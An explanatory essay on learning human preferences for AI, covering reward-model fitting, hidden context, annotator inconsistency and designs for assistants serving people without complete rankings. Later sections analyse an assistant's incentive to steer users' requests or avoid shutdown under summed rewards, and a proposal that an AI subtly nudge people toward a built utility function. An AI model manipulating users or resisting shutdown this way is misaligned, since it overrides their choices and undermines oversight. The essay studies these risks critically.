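Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, doesn't help here. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward. A sensible explanation of Nadia's behaviour is that she wants a long-lasting light bulb and sometimes misreads labels. A program that produces this planner and reward needs only a few more lines to apply one to the other, which gives her behaviour, and to turn that behaviour into any of the three explanations above. Each of them is therefore at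 most a few lines longer than the sensible one. They are probably much shorter, because the sensible explanation also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious each one is. A sensible explanation of people's responses to arbitrary anchors would even have to specify why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Simplicity also can't rule out the opposite of the sensible explanation. If we put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward, the explanation becomes that Nadia wants bulbs that fail quickly and is very bad at getting them. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program's length, but an AI that accepted this explanation would work against her.

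The argument has some gaps. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Mindermann and Armstrong assume a language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are complex. In his introduction to Armstrong's essay, Shah adds that the proof applies to simplicity measured by program length and does not clearly extend to the methods machine learning engineers use to favour simple models, though he finds the proof suggestive.

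### Assumptions that could settle the matter

A learner can still make progress if it is told something about the planner. Mindermann and Armstrong cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter divides a reward by 1 plus a multiple of the delay. Suppose sleeping late on Saturday gives the runner a reward of 6 that day, while running gives her a reward of 10 on Sunday. She divides each reward by 1 plus the number of days she has to wait.

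| When she decides | Sleeping late | Running | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 6/6 = 1.0 | 10/7 ≈ 1.4 | running |
| Saturday | 6/1 = 6.0 | 10/2 = 5.0 | sleeping |

A single pair of rewards now explains both choices. It also gives the learner a reason to help her run, since 10 is more than 6. But this depends on treating her impatience as part of the planner. If her impatience is part of what she wants, there is no error to correct on Saturday. Her choices are the same either way, so the learner has to get this assumption from something other than her choices.

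One source might be resource rationality, the theory that people make good use of limited time and mental capacity. Many biases could then be the best a limited mind could do in the environments where humans evolved. This makes the anti-rational planner implausible, because reliably finding the worst action would take as much thought as finding the best. It does not exclude the rational planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, since that planner takes hardly any computation, so a defender would also have to restrict which reward functions count. Mindermann and Armstrong think the approach would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they consider certainly false.

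Another reply is that people already do what the theorem seems to forbid. Anyone who watches Nadia pick the wrong bulb can guess what she wanted, other observers will guess the same, and she will confirm it. Mindermann and Armstrong answer that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. The theorem doesn't rule out an AI learning human preferences if it has these assumptions too. A language model probably absorbs many of them from text, but a developer still has to decide that the AI should treat ordinary human judgements as evidence of what people want.

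Shared assumptions work best in the cases that were already easiest to interpret. Nadia's neighbours would agree about the light bulb but might disagree about whether she really wanted the better-paid job. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also note that even trivial changes, such as reordering the questions, can alter how people judge their own values.

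Armstrong goes further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He argues that a person's preferences are an interpretation rather than a fact about the world, and that this interpretation seems natural because humans instinctively share it. The commenter Veedrac objects by comparing preferences to temperature. We could use a temperature scale that rises or falls as things get hotter, and simplicity favours neither, yet some things really are hotter than others. Likewise, there can be a truth about whether Nadia prefers a happy life to one of agony, even though many mathematical models fit her. Armstrong replies that a generic outside observer would not describe humans as having any specific set of preferences.

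Veedrac seems right that the theorem does not establish this. The theorem treats two explanations as equally acceptable if they produce the same behaviour, but they may describe different processes in the brain. Nadia and Omar, for example, chose the same cafés for different reasons. But we could use evidence from the brain to decide between a planner and its opposite only if we had already agreed which brain processes count as wanting something.

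### Three fits of a reward model

Developers of reward models avoid much of this ambiguity by assuming a planner. The Bradley-Terry formula describes a person who has a score for each option and picks the higher-scoring option more often, which rules out anti-rational planning. Fitting the formula still produces scores if the person has no single ordering. The best-fitting scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number, because if an option won more often than predicted, raising its score would improve the fit.

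Nadia's choices among three restaurants can form a cycle. She picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. If she faces each pair equally often, every restaurant wins half of its comparisons, so all three scores are equal and the model predicts a 50% chance for every pair. The model would learn the same scores from someone who was indifferent between the restaurants, even though that person's choices would split 50 to 50 and Nadia's split 67 to 33. A developer might not notice the poor fit, because the average loss would be 0.69 and a model that predicted the correct probability for every pair would only reduce it to 0.64.

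Now suppose that the runner chooses running over sleeping 90% of the time on Mondays and 10% of the time on Saturdays. If 60% of the data come from Mondays, running wins 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58% of the comparisons overall. The fitted difference in scores is ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32, which is a slight preference for running. But the true differences are +2.20 on Mondays and −2.20 on Saturdays, so her preference is strong on both days. The fitted difference also falls short of their weighted average, which is 0.44. If only 30% of the data came from Mondays, running would win 34% of the time and sleeping would have the higher score. Which activity the AI tried to promote would then depend on when the questions were asked.

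*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the standard model assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism. Some newer models let the rationality parameter β vary between people or types of context. If the runner chose running 90% of the time on Mondays and 60% on Saturdays, a varying β could explain the difference, because she could have the same scores on both days and be less reliable on Saturdays. If she chose running only 10% of the time on Saturdays, fitting the same scores would require a negative β on those days. That would describe someone who tends to do the opposite of what she wants, which is a milder form of anti-rational planning. Reversing the scores on Saturdays would fit the data just as well.

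The third case is a preferential gap. Nadia picks job A+ over job A 95% of the time, because it pays more. She can't rank job B against either, so she picks B half the time in each comparison. If she faces each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.66 for A+, 0 for B and −0.66 for A.

| Comparison | Nadia's choices | What the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |
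| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% |

The model has put B between the other two jobs, although none of her choices suggested that it belonged there. It also understates her one firm preference. If she had compared A+ with A ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the model would predict that she picks A+ over B about 78% of the time, even though her choices between A+ and B would be the same. A system trained to maximise these scores would always choose A+ over B and B over A.

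The scores lose information from all three sets of choices. A different model could record the cycle, the two contexts or the even splits, and could use her choices involving A+ to tell a gap from indifference.

### Context missing from the data

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but does not reach the reward model. This could be the day of the week, who is answering, the instructions they were following, or random errors of judgement. The developers' data may combine all of these.

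They prove that a reward model with hidden context ranks options by Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an option to each of the others. In Nadia's case, A+ has a count of (95% + 50%)/2 = 72.5%, B has 50% and A has 27.5%, so B ends up in the middle. The proof assumes unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each option any score, independently of the others. A neural network gives similar answers similar scores, so it may only approximate this ranking.

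*Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk about this work, mentions cases in which the learned ranking matches that of an underlying utility function. Suppose Nadia has one true score for each option, and hidden context only adds random errors of the same kind to every score. Then an option with a higher true score will beat each rival more often than a lower-scoring option does, so it will have a higher Borda count.

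Hidden context can also reverse a ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college and offers them information about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose the 80% of users from richer families find this information 1 point worse than the alternative, while the 20% from poorer families find it 10 points better. On average, it is better by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it 1.39 points lower, and the chatbot learns to mention it less. Fitting the model to numerical ratings instead would recover the average, if a point meant the same thing to everyone.

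Borda counts can depend on options that nobody is likely to choose. Suppose that three annotators in five rank A above B above C, and the other two rank B above C above A. Then 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, so A's Borda count is 60%. But everyone prefers B to C, so B's Borda count is (40% + 100%)/2 = 70%. The fitted scores predict that people will choose B over A about 58% of the time, but they do so only 40% of the time. If the developers had left C out, A would have scored higher than B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also warns that Borda-like learning can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head.

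The same arithmetic applies if the five rankings belong to one person on five different days. C would then act like a decoy, except that it would affect the learner's ranking without changing any of the person's choices between A and B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines an answer's Borda score relative to the pool of answers from which developers draw its rivals, so changing the pool can change the winner even with unlimited data.

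Annotators could take advantage of this. If the three who favour A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives people an incentive to misreport their preferences. A learner that took the answers at face value would be wrong about C, even though each annotator had a complete and transitive ranking.

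Developers can sometimes detect when hidden context has affected people's choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues used data in which some annotators had instructions to favour helpful answers and others had instructions to favour answers that did not comply with harmful requests. A model that estimated a range of scores for each answer could identify where the two aims conflicted without being told which instructions each annotator had followed. Detecting the conflict does not establish which aim should take priority.

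### What a comparison measures

Even if people have a complete and stable preference ordering, a learner can get it wrong by misinterpreting their comparisons. Most research on learning from pairs of clips of behaviour assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available.

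A delivery van is five steps from its destination and gets a reward of −1 for each step. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in another it drives two steps away. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so people should be indifferent on the usual assumption that they compare these sums. But the van needs three more steps after the first clip and seven after the second, which brings the totals to −5 and −9. The best possible total is −5, so the first clip has no regret and the second has a regret of 4. If people actually judge by regret, a learner that assumes they add up rewards will wrongly infer that moving towards the destination is rewarding in itself.

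Knox and colleagues tested both ideas with a delivery game on a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and most steps carried a small penalty. They taught the scoring to online workers, showed them pairs of short clips and asked which they preferred. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. A model that always gave each clip a 50% chance of being preferred had an average loss of 0.69. Predicting choices from the sum of rewards reduced the loss to 0.62, and predicting them from regret reduced it to 0.57.

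Regret was therefore the better model, but neither predicted individual answers well. The losses correspond to giving people's actual answers a probability of roughly 57% under the regret model and 54% under the other. Some of the error was unavoidable, because people could answer "same", and neither model could do better than an even split on those pairs. With enough data, both models learned to drive the van nearly as well as possible, but the regret model reached that level more often when there was less data.

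The experimenters chose the reward function, so there was something to learn. Even so, comparisons based on summed reward can fail to identify it. Adding 2 to the reward for every step would raise the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so comparisons between them would not change. But each step would now add 1 point instead of subtracting 1, and the best policy could be to drive around for ever instead of reaching the destination. Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons are enough to identify the best policies. The proof assumes people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less likely in unfamiliar tasks.

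Developers of language models usually have people compare single answers, which count as clips of one step. If people judge such clips only by their immediate reward, their comparisons contain no information about how much they discount later rewards. The runner's impatience, for example, would not show up in these comparisons.

### Answers from people with nothing to report

Some people answer even when they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for cases where one person had rated the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, which contains ratings of how harmful various prompts are, 36% did. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

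They also examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 of these, including the repeated greeting, the material gave no basis for a preference, and that in another 14 people had formed a view on the spot. One person rated a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it could seem either balanced or evasive. These counts do not measure how often people lack preferences in general, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency and classified them by judgement.

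These errors may not cancel out across many people, as random errors would tend to. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Part of the difference in ratings could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether removing such annotators would produce better reward models.

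If someone prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, developers can reasonably treat this as a weak preference. But a person who has no view and tends to pick whichever answer appears first could produce the same 75%. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) lists several biases of this kind that do not shrink as a dataset grows, including the effects of answer order, missing variables and questions that people decline to answer. It also cites evidence from PRISM that people's preferences in conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in a survey beforehand.

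*Hidden Consensus* (2026) reports recent findings that the choice of rating scale and how developers handle disagreement can change how a trained model behaves. It also argues that methods designed to respect diverse views can still turn several acceptable answers into one target. For a person with a gap in their preferences, that target would be a preference that neither they nor anyone else had expressed.

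Letting people decline to choose does not solve the problem if developers discard those answers. Knox and colleagues allowed "can't tell" as an answer but excluded it from their data, much as Christiano and colleagues had excluded pairs that their contractors could not compare. Suppose Nadia says "can't tell" whenever job B is an option. Only her comparisons between A+ and A remain, which don't show where B belongs. Developers often add a slight pull towards zero to keep scores from growing too large. This would give B a score of 0, halfway between the other two jobs, and the model would predict that she picks A+ over B about 81% of the time. When she had to choose and split her answers evenly, the prediction was 66%, so discarding her "can't tell" answers strengthens the preference that the model wrongly attributes to her.

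Developers could keep these answers and add a separate option for "neither better nor equal". Wang doubts that this would work on a large scale, because using the option correctly takes careful conceptual work, and a small group of trained experts would not represent everyone else. Using small improvements to test for gaps would require no special training, but would take many more questions per pair of options than developers usually ask.

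## How an AI could act for people who have no complete ordering

Suppose Nadia asks an AI assistant to answer her two job offers and plan her Saturdays. The assistant has to act even where she has no ranking, because an unanswered offer will lapse. Researchers have suggested four kinds of design. The assistant could build an ordering for her, act only on comparisons that hold in every context, aim at something other than her preferences, or treat her preferences as something it changes.

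### Building an ordering from partial preferences

Armstrong accepts that human preferences are contradictory, changeable and full of gaps, but proposes building a utility function from them. He starts from "partial preferences", each of which compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor, within a person's mental picture of the world. Because these comparisons take place in the mind, they can contain information that behaviour does not reveal. Armstrong admits that designers are choosing to assume these are the person's preferences. The system would find partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions, since a long conversation could create preferences instead of revealing them.

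He wants a utility function because he expects it to be more stable than other kinds of preferences in an agent that can modify itself. He is looking for an adequate function and does not claim that people already have one.

*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the method to a robot that takes blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes") from a conveyor belt and sorts them into bins. Each of the robot's preferences has a weight, which is the average strength it reports when someone asks in different wordings. It has four preferences about where a rube should be:

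- The rube bin is better than the blegg bin (weight 20).
- The rube bin is better than the floor (weight 12).
- The floor is better than the blegg bin (weight 12).
- The floor is better than the conveyor belt (weight 2).

The robot's preferences about bleggs are weaker, so the matching weights are 3 lower. The first three are 17, 9 and 9, and the last preference disappears because weights cannot be negative. The robot also has a preference, with weight 1, against any object moving a step further along the belt.

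These weights do not quite fit together. If the rube bin is 12 better than the floor, and the floor is 12 better than the blegg bin, then the rube bin should be 24 better than the blegg bin, not 20. *Toy model piece 5: combining partial preferences* gives a rule for finding a compromise. When each preference compares just two options, the rule picks the utilities that make this sum as small as possible:

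Σ wᵢ · (wᵢ − [U(better) − U(worse)])²

Here wᵢ is the weight of preference i. The weight sets both how far apart the two options' scores should be and how much it matters to get that distance right. If the floor scores 0, the right bin a and the wrong bin −a, the sum for rubes is 20(20 − 2a)² + 24(12 − a)², which is smallest when a is about 10.46. For bleggs, the best value of a is about 8.60.

The robot also has preferences about its preferences. It wants its attitudes to rubes and bleggs to mirror each other (weight 1) and only its preferences about the bins to matter (weight 2). The wish to count only the bins deletes both preferences about the belt, since neither has a weight above 2. The wish for symmetry moves each remaining weight by 1 towards its counterpart, so the rube weights become 19, 11 and 11, and the blegg weights 18, 10 and 10. The compromise is now about 9.84 for rubes and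 9.22 for bleggs. A wish for symmetry with a weight of 1.5 would have made them equal.

The robot might also want the method to work differently, for example by giving less weight to preferences whose strength varies with the wording. The method then mixes the results with and without this change, in proportions that depend partly on a default weight that a designer has to choose for the standard procedure. Designers may also have to decide which of the robot's answers count, because its answers can change during the task. Before work starts, the robot does not mind whether it or a second robot does the sorting, but halfway through it wants to have achieved at least as much as the second robot.

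The most important default here is that when no chain of comparisons connects two groups of options, the method gives both groups the same average utility. For example, the robot has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg anywhere else. A blegg therefore scores +2 at the start of the belt and −2 once it has left the room, although the common-sense values would be 0 and −4. The robot's wish to count only the bins happens to remove these odd values.

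Nadia may have no such wish. Suppose she prefers job A+ to job A with a weight of 1, and cannot rank job B against either. The method gives A+ a score of 0.5, B a score of 0 and A a score of −0.5, so B beats A. Now suppose she hears about two worse versions of job A, each 1 point below the one before. The four versions score 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, while B still scores 0, so A now beats B even though she has learned nothing new about either job.

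Armstrong expects that if the method includes people's strong and general preferences, such as not wanting everyone to die, the result will avoid disasters even if it is only a rough approximation. This defence is reasonable where people have firm preferences, but it gives no reason to fill a gap in their preferences one way rather than another.

In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Charlie Steiner sympathises with the project but doubts that it has the right components. He compares it to early image recognition, in which researchers spent years designing features by hand before larger models with few such features did better. He suspects that much of the difficulty is in finding the partial preferences, because the system has to identify both what Nadia prefers and the mental picture she was using. He also distrusts the steps that use preferences about preferences,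 since people often recommend ways of reasoning that would be disastrous in practice. For example, Nadia might say she wants her values to be simple without noticing that the simplest version leaves out her father.

Steiner also worries about how detailed an AI's description of what people want will be. Nadia wants to be healthy, and with present medicine it makes little difference whether an AI records this as "healthy" or as a list of what each organ should be doing. If machines could replace her organs, replacing them might fit the first description but would not fit the second. Steiner expects a system trained only to predict people to drift towards the more detailed description. A commenter replies that advanced AI will have to generalise well anyway, and that it could look for cases where its interpretations of what Nadia wants conflict and ask her about those. Steiner doubts that people's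 answers about such remote cases would be reliable. The experiments on framing and pricing give him some support, since people answered inconsistently about much simpler options.

### Acting only on comparisons that hold everywhere

An assistant could instead leave the gaps in a person's ordering unfilled and use only the comparisons that never change. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed such a theory in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They describe a choice by its menu and its "ancillary conditions", such as the time of day or the order of the options, which may affect the choice but should not affect how good the options are. A person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never pick y when x is available, whatever the other options and conditions are.

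The theory does not assume a hidden ordering, and the relation it produces cannot be circular. Suppose Nadia unambiguously chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Offered all three, she could not pick B while A was available, C while B was available, or A while C was available. But she has to pick something, so no such circle can exist. Every finite menu therefore has at least one option that no other option unambiguously beats.

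The drawback is how little may remain. Suppose the runner who turns off her alarm has four ways to spend Saturday morning, and ranks them differently at different times:

| When she chooses | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Monday | run, read, sleep, clean the oven |
| Friday night | read, sleep, run, clean the oven |
| Saturday at six | sleep, read, run, clean the oven |

She ranks only three of the six pairs of activities the same way every time, and in each of those she prefers the other activity to cleaning the oven. An assistant could rule out the oven, but would have no basis for choosing among the other three activities. Observing her in a new context could remove some of these consistent rankings but never add any. Occasional slips could also remove them. If she picks reading over the oven 99 times in 100, the chance of seeing no exception in 100 choices is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about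 37%.

Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to discard choices when other evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options, as Nadia did with the light bulbs. Discarding choices restores some comparisons, but the observer's selection determines which ones. Without the choices on Saturday at six, reading beats sleeping. Without Monday's choices, reading and sleeping both beat running. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that preferences alone cannot settle which conditions are ancillary, because this requires a judgement about what is good for people. For example, someone has to decide whether being tired on Saturday distorts the runner's choice or gives her a good reason to sleep.

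A system could apply the same caution to a person's values by learning a separate utility function for each value and acting only when the functions agree. Benavoli and colleagues study this in a game between a person and a robot designed to help her. The robot can carry out a plan, do nothing or defer to the person, who then allows the plan or switches the robot off. In the basic version, the person has one utility function. If the robot's model of her includes random errors but no uncertainty about her utilities, it never defers, because deferring would only give her a chance to choose wrongly.

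Forcing people to choose between incomparable options can make them seem unreliable to the robot even if they make no errors. Suppose the weight Nadia puts on income averages 60% but typically varies by about 10 percentage points from one choice to the next. Job A scores higher than job B whenever the weight is above 62.5%, so she picks A about 40% of the time. She still always picks A+ over A, because it is better at every weight. A robot that assumes a single utility function will conclude that she is unreliable when income and meaning conflict. If it is also sure of her average weights, it will choose B without asking her.

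Benavoli and colleagues therefore let the person say that two options are incomparable, and have the robot compare actions only by whether one dominates another. If the person makes no errors, neither acting nor doing nothing can dominate deferring. This guarantee is weaker than the one in the game with a single utility function, where deferring is the best action for an uncertain robot if the person makes no errors. If a plan would raise Nadia's income but make her work less meaningful, deferring may not dominate carrying it out. Benavoli and colleagues add a rule that the robot takes no action when it cannot rank its options.

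The more values the robot considers, the less often they all agree. If each value is equally likely to favour either of two options, independently of the others, the chance that m values all favour the same one is 2 × (1/2)^m. That is 50% for two values, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. People's values are often correlated, so they would all agree more often than this, but an assistant would still return many decisions to Nadia.

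She may want to choose her own job, but she would not want to answer questions about every email. Benavoli and colleagues find that when messages are a burden, even a robot helping a person who makes no errors should defer to her only if it is uncertain enough for her answer to justify that burden. Her answer may also depend on how the robot asks. Waiting is not always neutral either, because if the employer offering job A wants a reply by Friday, doing nothing until Monday turns the job down.

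### Aiming at the standards of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to meet the standards appropriate to their role, and to use people's preferences as information about how to do so. They argue that developers already do something similar. Annotators who compare two answers usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which they would personally like to receive. A reward model trained on these judgements estimates a standard for good answers, even if its developers say it learns human preferences.

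Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest holding a general-purpose system to the standard of a good assistant. A good assistant does not assume that a preference from one context holds in another. It recognises that some choices are hard, and helps the person make an informed decision without claiming that one option is best. It respects the values behind a request, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and may refuse to help the person harm others. With Nadia's job offers, it would explain what each job involves and leave the choice to her, which does not require her to have a complete ordering. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward function can be appropriate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade price against quality.

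One might instead give the assistant a different reward function for each context, written R(s, c), where s is the state and c is the context, such as Nadia's latest instruction. Within each context, the assistant would then have a complete ordering. The trouble comes if it maximises the total over all contexts:

U = Σ R(s_t, c_t)

Suppose the assistant usually earns 9 points for drafting an email and 4 for answering a question about caring for Nadia's father. If she asks for five of each in a week, it earns 65 points. If it could get her to ask for six emails and only four answers about her father, it would earn 70. It therefore has a reason to make its advice about her father discouraging, if it loses fewer points by doing so than it gains. This incentive arises because adding up the rewards gives the assistant a complete ordering across contexts as well as within them, even though neither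 reward function includes a term for influencing what she asks. Shutdown is an extreme case, because it moves the assistant to a context where it never earns points again.

A designer could try to balance the contexts by adding 5 points to every answer about Nadia's father, but the balance would have to hold as the assistant and its tasks changed. If the assistant improved and began to earn 6 points for these answers instead of 4, each would be worth 11, and the assistant would gain by making her worry about him more.

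Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions strict priority, so that no amount of other reward can outweigh them. A fixed bonus for obeying might not be enough, because a bonus of 100 points outweighs ten unfinished tasks worth 9 points each, but not twelve. They think strict priorities work best for clear instructions such as "shut down", and are much harder to apply to vague requirements such as avoiding harm.

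Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the system incomplete preferences too. It would completely order all histories with the same contexts at the same times, but have no preference between histories whose contexts differ. For example, the assistant would prefer a good email followed by good advice to a bad email followed by good advice, but it would have no preference between a day with one email and one question about Nadia's father and a day with two emails. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such preferences locally complete, and adapt the idea from Thornley's work on systems that neither seek nor avoid shutdown.

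A system with such gaps would have no reason to steer Nadia towards particular requests, but also no reason to avoid it. If a flattering answer happened to change what she asked next, the system's preferences would not count against giving that answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say it is unclear how to build in these gaps at scale. Thornley and colleagues have a training method for the shutdown problem, but it may not work for changes of context.

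Edelman and colleagues propose replacing preference orderings with what they call thick models of value, which record why something matters to a person and how it relates to other things they value. A ranking that puts career above relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. A thick model should distinguish the two, and also separate values from addictions and passing fads. Edelman and colleagues compare such a model to a grammar, because it would limit what can count as a value without saying which values anyone should have. In one of their examples, an assistant asks what a user means by "health" and learns that she wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

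The main objection to both proposals is that standards and values can be as unsettled as preferences. The annotators in PluriHarms, whose repeated ratings often disagreed, were judging harm, which is the kind of standard Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind. People also disagree with each other about standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, but counting those users would not settle whether copyright holders should have a veto. A thick model might show that Nadia cares about both honesty and kindness, and why, but not which should come first when her friend asks about his concert.

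One advantage of standards over hidden preferences is that people can make them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by each kind of system to negotiate its standards, and a negotiated rule can be legitimate even if nobody had it in mind beforehand. So evidence that Nadia has no fixed ranking of jobs does not undermine a rule that assistants should leave such choices to users. But the rule does not determine which job the assistant should describe first, and the order might affect her choice.

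### Preferences that the system changes

If an assistant can influence what Nadia wants, its designers have to decide which of her preferences to judge the result by. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) models this problem by making a person's current reward function part of the state of the world, so that the system's actions can change it. The system then has to learn how people's tastes change as well as what they are. The paper compares eight objectives for such a system.

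An example shows how these objectives differ. Suppose an app chooses what Nadia sees for ten days, either long articles or angry video clips. At first, a day of articles is worth 5 to her and a day of clips is worth 2. After two days of clips, her tastes change, and articles are worth 1 and clips 9. Without the app, she would read articles on five of the ten days and her tastes would stay the same. Four of the objectives score the two plans as follows:

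| Tastes used to score each day | Ten days of articles | Ten days of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has on that day | 50 | 76 |
| Those she has at the end | 50 | 90 |
| Those she had at the start | 50 | 20 |
| Those she would have had without the app | 50 | 20 |

Reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards as they occur, which here means using the tastes she has on each day. The app would then show her clips to change her tastes. Using her tastes at the end gives it an even stronger incentive to do so.

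Other objectives limit what the app may do. If it considers only the current day, it picks articles, because they are worth more to her at the start. It also picks them if it must leave her tastes as they would have been without it. A stricter rule accepts only plans that are at least as good as leaving her alone by every set of tastes she might have. Ten days of articles meet this rule, because they score 50 by her original tastes and 10 by her changed ones, while leaving her alone scores 25 and 5. Ten days of clips fail it, because they score only 20 by her original tastes. The remaining objective uses whichever tastes the designers consider correct, so they have to know which those are.

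Suppose the choice is instead between pop music and opera, with the same numbers. Opera bores Nadia for two evenings, and then she loves it. No rule that uses only these numbers can treat the two cases differently, so the objectives that protected her from the clips would also keep her from opera, and the others would give her both. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of their eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious.

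Asking Nadia beforehand could help, since she might agree to learn about opera but not to become angrier. It would help less with changes she cannot understand until they have happened. This approach also still needs an ordering. The model allows Nadia's tastes to change from day to day, but it gives her a complete reward function at each moment, so it cannot represent her lack of a ranking between the two jobs.

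Some of these objectives also need a baseline that designers may be unable to find. If asking Nadia what she prefers helps to form the preference, as Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment*, nobody can be sure what she originally wanted or what she would have wanted without the system, especially if she has used it for years. Designers could then limit how an assistant influences her, but could not build one that learned from her without influencing her.

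Armstrong's method can lead an AI to influence people deliberately. He suggests that if people were confident that the finished utility function was safe, they might want the AI to nudge them subtly towards accepting it, because people tend to rebel when a machine tells them what they really want. The AI would then be using an ordering built to represent Nadia's preferences as a reason to change them.

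### Language models that rank what their users have not

An AI system may also have preferences of its own. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a life. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted utilities to the answers, allowing for some random variation around each utility. More capable models answered more decisively, and their answers fitted the utilities better. Among the most capable, the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A) was below 1%. Random choices would produce cycles 25% of the time, so this is good evidence that the answers have structure.

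It is weaker evidence that the models have complete preferences. The models had to pick one of the two outcomes, and if a model always chose whichever came first, the method recorded it as indifferent. The method therefore could not distinguish a gap in a model's preferences from a tie or a habit of picking the first option. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the cultural preferences language models express can change with small differences in the prompt. They also argued that forcing a model to choose can make it seem to have preferences that it would not express if it could answer neutrally.

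The two sets of results are compatible, because consistency within one format, as in the Dutch budget experiment, does not guarantee consistency in another. Mazeika and colleagues compared models with one another, so the trend they found does not show that models have more complete preferences than people. They tested models from early 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be more consistent if the trend has continued.

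A model can influence its users by favouring the same option whenever they ask a common question, even if its ranking varies in other contexts. Suppose a million people, like Nadia, have no ranking of jobs A and B, and would split evenly if left alone. If three in ten follow an assistant that always recommends B, and the rest still split evenly, 65% will take job B. The assistant has not overruled anyone's preference, because none of them had one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention careers as a case in which a system with a complete ordering might push people towards an outcome before they have formed a preference.

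The influence could also be hard to detect afterwards. Choosing an option tends to make people value it more, so many of those who took job B may come to prefer it. If developers trained the next model on these people's answers, the data would seem to confirm the first model's ranking.

An assistant that recommended A and B equally often would preserve the even split, but it would not help Nadia decide. It could instead tell her that nothing she has said favours either job, and ask how much income and meaning matter to her. She would at least know the decision was still open, though her answer might depend on whether the assistant mentioned income or meaning first.
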